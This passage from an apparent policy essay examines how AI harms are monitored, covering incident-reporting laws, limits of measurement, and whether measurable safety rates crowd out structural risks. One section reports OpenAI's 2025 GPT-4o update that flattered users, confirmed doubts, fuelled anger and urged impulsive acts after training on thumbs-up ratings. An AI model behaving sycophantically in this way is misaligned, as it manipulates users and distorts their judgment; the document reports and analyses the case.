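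Linked records can also explain a disappointing result. Oreopoulos and Low matched pupils' messages to the AI tutor Khanmigo with records of their exercises. The typical pupil wrote to the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Someone who saw only the test scores might have concluded that the tutor's explanations were poor. In Sierra Leone, Google could not link conversations to individual test results because pupils shared tablets.

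Without a company's records, researchers have to use what people make public. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied users' social media posts and found that users expressed more grief and more interest in other people, but also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. It is hard to rule out from posts alone that people may turn to a companion chatbot when their lives are already getting worse.

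Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest that governments request data on the volume of AI use by industry and region, and on the minutes of downtime each month. With regional figures, researchers could test whether jobs or exam results changed more in places where AI use grew faster. Such figures may reveal commercial secrets, but totals threaten privacy less than transcripts do. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom.

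### Reporting incidents

A trial or survey measures only the outcomes that researchers thought of in advance. Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody expected, and several proposals borrow the idea from pharmacovigilance. Alan Balendran and colleagues (2024) apply it to AI in medicine under the name "algorithmovigilance". For general-purpose AI, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend mandatory reports of a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports of lesser harms. They fear that a broader requirement would discourage participation or produce too many poor reports. But voluntary reporting misses most drug reactions, and it would probably miss most of the lesser harms from AI too.

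The most specific plans are for mental health. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collected cases from news media, technology journalism and academic databases, and called for continuous surveillance because no systematic monitoring existed. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop whose participants asked for more standardised measures of harm. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians briefly report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part. Patients could agree to donate their conversations, and researchers would ideally link these to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

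Morrin and colleagues hope this would replace anecdotes with denominators and effect sizes. But the reports alone, like reports of drug reactions, would not provide the denominator, which is the total number of chatbot users. Clinics could help estimate it by asking a random sample of all their patients, including those who have never had such an episode, about chatbot use.

Some reporting is now compulsory for developers of the most powerful models:

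| Law | Events that developers must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries after a loss of control or the theft of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
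| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours | January 2027, as enacted |

The EU's duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and developers above it have further duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

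None of these reporting duties covers diffuse harm well. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a *single incident*. A chatbot that contributed to 10,000 deaths one at a time would not meet this definition. The EU's definition is broader because it includes incidents that lead indirectly to harm, and the Code counts serious harm to mental health. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could be reportable. But someone still has to connect a particular event to a particular model. If doctors find fewer growths in the bowel after getting used to AI, nobody could trace any single missed growth to their use of AI.

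The AI Act's separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes closer to covering diffuse harm, because the Act defines these risks to include negative effects on society as a whole. The Code names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider whether there are other systemic risks. They could decide that a loss of skills is one, but neither document specifically requires them to measure it.

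Stein and colleagues also cite Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, which require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor those systems after sale and report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants. However, an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

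Legal duties can cover diffuse harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess each year how they affect elections, public debate and mental well-being. The platforms do the assessments themselves, subject to an independent audit.

### What stays out of reach

Some effects are hard to measure because they reach everyone, which leaves no control group. If AI-generated images make people doubt real photographs, no city or school that uses the internet is isolated enough to be unaffected. Researchers can sometimes compare countries where a chatbot is available with countries where it is not, as in the study of Stack Overflow, but these countries differ in many other ways, and people in both groups read some of the same websites.

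Models also change faster than researchers can study them. During Google's nine-week trial, the Gemini app switched from one generation of the model to the next, and Khan Academy changed how its tutor appeared on the screen midway through the second year in Tennessee. A school deciding whether to adopt a product may not mind, since it too would get whatever version was current. But researchers can't attribute the result to any one model, and the next model may have different effects. Repeating a study helps, and Raymond and Dillon point out that companies keep reviewing their software contracts, so researchers could use the same method for each new generation of AI tools. If several generations had similar effects, the next one probably would too.

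A slow change that happens only once is even harder to measure. Suppose public trust in the courts was falling by 1 percentage point a year before AI and falls by 1.5 points a year afterwards. An annual survey of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3 points in either direction, so the extra fall would take about six years to exceed the error in a single survey. By then, elections, scandals and perhaps a recession could also have affected trust. Larger surveys would detect the change sooner, but could not show that AI had caused it. Any gradual loss of human control over institutions would be hard to measure for the same reasons, since it would happen at most once.

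### Scenarios, expert judgement and triggers

Where measurement fails, people can write scenarios that describe step by step how a harm might come about. *Gradual Disempowerment* is partly a scenario of this kind. A good scenario includes early signs to look for, such as governments becoming less responsive to voters. But vivid details make a scenario more convincing, even though each one makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

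Experts can weigh kinds of evidence that no formula combines, but their record of forecasting slow political change is poor. Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that the experts did little better, on average, than simple rules such as assuming that trends would continue. People forecast better when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. An expert who predicts what AI will do to universities by 2045 gets no such feedback, and accuracy on questions about next year may not carry over to questions about decades ahead.

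Institutions can also agree in advance on a trigger, a measured value at which they will act. A hospital might decide that if doctors' detection rate without AI falls by more than three percentage points, each doctor will do one procedure in five without AI. Agreeing before the data arrive makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But false alarms become likely if there are many triggers. With 20 independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Setting the triggers at more extreme values would reduce false alarms but also delay the response to real harm.

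An indicator can also turn out to mean something different from what people expected. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it thought would take about three years. Unemployment had nearly reached 7% within six months, but the economy was still weak, so the Bank kept rates low and replaced the threshold with a broader set of indicators. A trigger based on the hiring of junior programmers could be similarly misleading if a recession reduced hiring at the same time as AI did.

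A trigger also needs a baseline measured before deployment. Researchers could study the Polish doctors only because the hospitals had recorded how many growths the doctors found before they began using AI. For many other skills, such as writing a legal argument without help, nobody ran comparable tests before chatbots became common, and it is now too late to do so.

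## Do measurable rates draw attention away from structural risks?

A developer can measure a model's refusal rate in an afternoon, but finding out whether the model's users are losing a skill can take years. Critics of AI safety testing sometimes argue that this difference leads to crowding out, in which attention or effort moves from what is hard to measure to what is easy to measure. Showing that structural risks get little attention isn't enough to establish this causal claim, because they might have got just as little if nobody had calculated a refusal rate.

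### Rewarding one task out of two

The theory behind the claim comes from the economics of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

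In the model, an employer wants an employee to do two tasks but can measure only one. The employee is willing to do some of both for a fixed salary. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the employee does more of it, which may leave less energy for the other.

Suppose a safety team at an AI company spends 20 hours a week reducing the rate of harmful answers, which the company can measure, and 20 hours studying whether users are losing skills, which it can't. The company then offers a bonus for a lower rate. The team spends 28 hours a week on the rate and, because it is more tired, only 16 on skills. Each extra hour on the rate has cost half an hour on skills. The best bonus for the company to offer is

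best bonus = (B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

where B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured task, and s is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each extra measured hour. The denominator makes the bonus smaller if the measurements contain large random errors (σ² is their variance), if the employee dislikes risk (r), or if extra measured work quickly becomes harder to do (k).

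If an hour on skills is worth three times as much as an hour on the rate, B₁ − s × B₂ is 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5. The company is better off without a bonus, even if it can measure the rate perfectly. In the extreme case, where the two tasks are interchangeable hour for hour, any bonus for the measured task makes the employee abandon the other one. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home repairs seldom reward finishing on time. A builder with such a bonus would hurry at the expense of care and courtesy, which the owner can't easily measure.

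The model doesn't always predict crowding out. If doing one task makes the other easier, s is negative and a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both. For example, a team that reads real conversations to find harmful answers may also notice users who have stopped doing their own work. With s at −0.5, the formula's numerator becomes 2.5, so the company should offer a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated.

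Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company could have one team work on failure rates and pay a second team a fixed salary to study long-term effects. The bonus would then no longer give anyone a reason to neglect the unmeasured work, though the company could still move money from one team to the other.

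AI developers are more often rewarded for a good rate with praise, customers or a regulator's approval than with a bonus. A company can also hire more people, so its safety work isn't limited to the hours of a single team. The model therefore fits better if developers treat their spending on safety as fixed.

### When the measure itself goes wrong

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. For example, a model's failure rate on a fixed set of jailbreaks might be a good guide to its failure rate in real use until the developer trains the model on similar prompts. After that, the test rate could fall while the rate in real use stays the same.

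In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils answers to questions in a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. The scores became less accurate, and the pupils presumably learned less.

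In the multitask model, by contrast, the measured rate can remain accurate, because the damage is to work that nobody measures. An auditor who confirmed that a developer's published rates were accurate would rule out much of what Goodhart and Campbell warned about, but not the possibility that measured work had crowded out unmeasured work.

Yu and colleagues connect AI safety testing to both laws and warn that fixed metrics encourage gaming. Of the 210 tests in their review, 170 check only for known risks, using prompts or triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of known risks, and only two search for risks that nobody had anticipated. This imbalance is consistent with testers preferring easy measurements, but it could also arise without any reward for good scores, because it is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of.

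### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each report on seven topics. A report got 0 if it had no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Their quarterly figures for developers' release reports give these yearly averages:

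| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
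| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 2022 column covers only 17 models, and the mix of developers changed over the years. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models, but only vaguely in its most recent release. However, scores for bias and sensitive content rose again in the third quarter of 2025.

Reporting on environmental costs fell the most, though they are among the easiest of these topics to measure. Developers know what hardware they used and for how long, and several had published such figures before. If developers chose what to report mainly by how easy it is to measure, reporting on this topic should have fallen little. In interviews, one person at a for-profit developer said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said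 companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product or if regulation requires them.

Other interviews fit better with the theory that risks get more attention when they are easier to measure. Sensitive content got the most consistent coverage, and one interviewee said this was because it is easier to define and measure than the other topics. Others thought companies prioritised it because offensive output damages their reputation. Privacy and labour conditions got little coverage, partly because developers lacked reliable methods for evaluating them. Because there were only ten interviews, they can suggest explanations but are weak evidence for choosing between them.

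Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies of each topic, so an outside study that ignored bias would not have lowered the outside score for bias, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of power, because these depend on how people deploy a model. They also left out evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons. Their study is therefore good evidence that developers report unevenly on what they could report, but it can't show whether refusal or attack success rates drew effort away from structural risks, because it scored neither those rates nor those risks.

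### What companies study

Research papers are another sign of where attention goes. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to areas they considered high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

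These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, including those about making models faster or more capable. The paper's other figures imply that the same areas account for roughly a sixth of the papers on safety and reliability. That is still a modest share for such a wide range of problems, but it is about four times their 4% share of all generative AI papers.

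The keyword search could also miss relevant papers. Its medical terms include "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it might miss a paper that mentions patients but none of these terms. But some gaps are too large for this to explain. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers matched the keywords for effects on behaviour, such as "sycophancy" and "addictive", and according to Strauss and colleagues none of them covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Researchers have since studied these subjects more. The four-week trials of chatbot use and the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations appeared in the last month of the period searched or later.

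Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They also point out that companies have detailed records of how people use their models, which outsiders mostly lack. These explanations could all hold even if measurable rates drew no attention away from structural risks. Like the study of developers' reports, their search did not cover loss of skill or dependence on a few suppliers, so it is only indirect evidence about structural risks.

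### An update that passed its tests

In one well-documented case, good numbers outweighed a concern that nobody had measured. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

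OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. The update generally did well on collections of test prompts, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so they had no number to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

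Goodhart's law also seems to have played a part. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. A thumbs-down is usually a sign that something has gone wrong with an answer, so the ratings are informative. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and training on their ratings probably made the model more agreeable. The same ratings then couldn't reveal the problem in the A/B test. (In the Claude study, too, users gave high ratings to many conversations that could have distorted their judgment.)

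OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when it couldn't quantify them precisely. It said the safety tests that could block a release had until then mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to stop releases. So a developer may calculate a rate and still give it little weight in its decisions.

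The case shows that decision-makers can let favourable numbers override good judgment, but it is weaker evidence about structural risks, because sycophancy is a property of individual answers and testers can measure it once they decide to. The case also became public because the decision went badly. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers have had a bad feeling about an update that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how much weight those feelings deserve.

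### The EU's choice of systemic risks

Regulation could crowd out attention to structural risks on a larger scale, since companies must do what a regulator requires and may do little else. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to address only four systemic risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Earlier drafts listed more.

*Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) describes how the drafts of the GPAI Code of Practice changed. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and the second had a broader category of manipulation that threatened rights or democratic values. Both included large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, from March 2025, risks to democracy and fundamental rights became optional for developers to consider. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested in *Letter to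 Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they had never intended this. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's introduction gives bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of the risks.

In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, 5Rights Foundation and other organisations and researchers list three arguments for the change and reply to each:

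| Argument for making rights risks optional | Reply |
|---|---|
| Developers could comply more easily by using safety frameworks they already have | Almost none of those frameworks deals meaningfully with human rights |
| Risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, so the companies that build the products should deal with them | They also arise from how developers train models, and the Act covers the whole life of a model |
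| A systemic risk has to result from a model's most advanced capabilities | The Act also covers risks that are large because of a model's reach |

None of the arguments is about measurability, and the final choice of risks doesn't closely track how measurable they are. The mandatory list includes harmful manipulation, although its effects on a large population are hard to measure, and omits discrimination, for which researchers have many tests.

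According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code requires developers to define measurable levels of capability for each of the four mandatory risks and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For any other risk, developers may use different criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes a summary of the third draft in which the drafters made such levels mandatory only for selected risks. The drafters therefore allowed for risks that are hard to measure, but a developer that identifies one takes on extra work and has to set its own standard, which gives developers a reason not to look very hard for such risks.

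The final Code partly returned to the earlier drafts. When developers consider what other risks a model could pose, they must now draw on a list of examples that includes risks to mental health, economic security and democracy, and risks from the concentration of power. They must then decide which of the risks they identify are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must, among other things, be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

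This condition could exclude many structural risks. People can lose a skill by relying on a cheap, mediocre model, and a thousand hospitals can make the same mistake because they use the same model. Such risks depend more on how many people use a model than on how advanced it is. The Code mentions reach only as a contributing factor. The drafters wrote that they expected the duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies, so they had reason to focus on what makes the most advanced models different.

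### Other reasons for the imbalance

Developers and regulators may pay more attention to some risks because those risks are worse. If a model added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, and it would be reasonable to spend a lot on preventing this even though nobody can measure the probability well. Severity could explain the Code's concern with weapons and loss of control, but it doesn't explain well why sensitive content gets more detailed reporting than privacy.

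In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues observe that AI policy generally targets acute risks rather than harms spread across society. Policymakers may focus on acute risks because they consider them more severe, or because a sudden disaster is easier to notice. Small harms can together do more damage than one disaster, so a harm that is hard to notice isn't necessarily less severe.

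Developers may also concentrate on models because models are what they control. A developer can retrain a model to refuse more harmful requests, but it can't decide how courts handle a flood of claims or whether schools hold oral examinations. An hour it spends on the model may therefore do more good than an hour it spends on schools, even if the problem in schools is larger. This division of labour is sensible if somebody else works on schools. But university researchers don't control commercial models, and the share of their papers on the high-risk areas was only slightly higher than the companies' share. Poor access to data may partly explain why the difference was so small.

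Commercial interest best explains the decline in environmental reporting, because developers could count the figures and had published them before. It is also consistent with the attention given to offensive content, since a single screenshot of it can embarrass a company in a way that a gradual loss of skill can't. But companies have also published some findings that made them look bad, including those in the Claude study, so commercial interest doesn't determine everything they report.

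The hardest problem for the theory that measurable rates crowd out work on structural risks is that nobody knows what developers would have done without the rates. They might have studied structural risks, or they might have spent the time making the model faster. A fall in the share of papers on structural risks wouldn't prove the theory either, because the number of such papers could still be rising. If a field grows from 100 papers a year, 5 of them on structural risks, to 1,000 papers a year, 40 of them on structural risks, the share falls from 5% to 4% while the number rises eightfold.

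The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than the critics' claim. Attention is uneven, and the GPT-4o update shows that a good score can lead people to override a concern they haven't measured. But the decline in environmental reporting and the choice of risks in the Code have better explanations than ease of measurement, and none of the studies tracked whether effort moved from one kind of work to another.

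### How numbers can bring a harm to notice

Counting can also direct attention towards people whom developers have neglected. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for identifying gender from photographs. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a difference that overall accuracy figures had hidden.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again in a study published in 2019. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The companies might have improved at different speeds anyway, but the comparison suggests that publishing a company's error rate can make the company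 act. It also fits the theory that attention follows measurement, and in this case the result was good for the people concerned.

Raman and colleagues argue that collecting and disclosing information can itself reduce harm. For instance, audits that revealed racial disparities in predictive policing led to public protest and the suspension of some systems. They add that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability if people lack the context to understand it or the means to demand a remedy. Even so, companies' reluctance to publish environmental figures suggests that they expect disclosure to have consequences.

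Published studies of how people use chatbots have had a similar role. When OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it also announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. OpenAI was already working on the problem before it published the estimate, but a test that runs before every release is harder to forget than a research project, and outsiders can ask why a result got worse. The states that sued Meta also relied partly on percentages from the company's own surveys.

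Usage data can also help with questions about structural risk. Raman and colleagues cite the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses Claude conversations to study how AI is spreading through different kinds of work. The index can show, for example, that programmers use Claude far more than builders do, but not whether programmers are losing their jobs. In early 2025 Strauss and colleagues criticised Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, because it covered people using Claude's own app but not businesses that build Claude into their products. Anthropic later added business use to the index. Developers can leave out an important group when they choose what to count, but outsiders can object to a published count more easily than to a private judgment.

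Safety statistics are most useful when someone can challenge what gets measured. A developer that publishes 50 failure rates and nothing about users' dependence on its product may look thorough, and a busy regulator might not think to ask about it. If an independent body chose some of the measures, the developer would have less opportunity to leave out embarrassing ones.

### How to test for crowding out

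The explanations make different predictions, so researchers could find out which ones are right:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Crowding out | When one problem gets an easy test, the same people do less work on related problems that lack one |
| Severity | Effort changes when experts revise their estimates of harm, whether or not a test exists |
| Control | Developers neglect institutions, but governments and other bodies with power over them don't |
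| Commercial interest | Companies stop reporting countable harms when the figures become embarrassing |
| Numbers create accountability | Work on a neglected harm increases after somebody publishes a figure for it |

A new test for sycophancy could increase work on sycophancy while reducing work on loss of skill. Its total effect would then depend on which problem was worse.

The best evidence for crowding out would be records of the hours people spend on each problem before and after a new test becomes available. Researchers could compare the change in teams that have the test with the change in similar teams still waiting for it, as in the study of GitHub's customers. Hours are a better measure than shares of time, because a team that hires more people to run the new test will spend a smaller share of its time on other problems even if it spends as many hours on them as before.

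The multitask model also predicts that the loss will be largest where the same people do both kinds of work, and small where separate teams with separate budgets do them. If both arrangements showed the same decline, the likely cause would be something other than competition for people's time, such as a company-wide loss of interest.

A funder of safety research could test this by giving 60 research groups the same grant to study both a model's failure rates and its long-term effects on users, then randomly choosing half of them to appear on a public ranking of their work on failure rates. If the ranked groups did less work on long-term effects, the ranking would be the cause. Hours alone don't show whether a group learned anything, so experts who don't know which groups were ranked could judge the quality of the work on long-term effects.

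Such an experiment would show how researchers respond to a ranking, but a company with products to sell may respond differently. Studying companies would require records of staff time and budgets, which they have little reason to publish. A regulator could request these records from the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind, but that is too few for a reliable statistical comparison. Comparing teams within each company would give more cases, as long as the company introduced its new tests to some teams before others.
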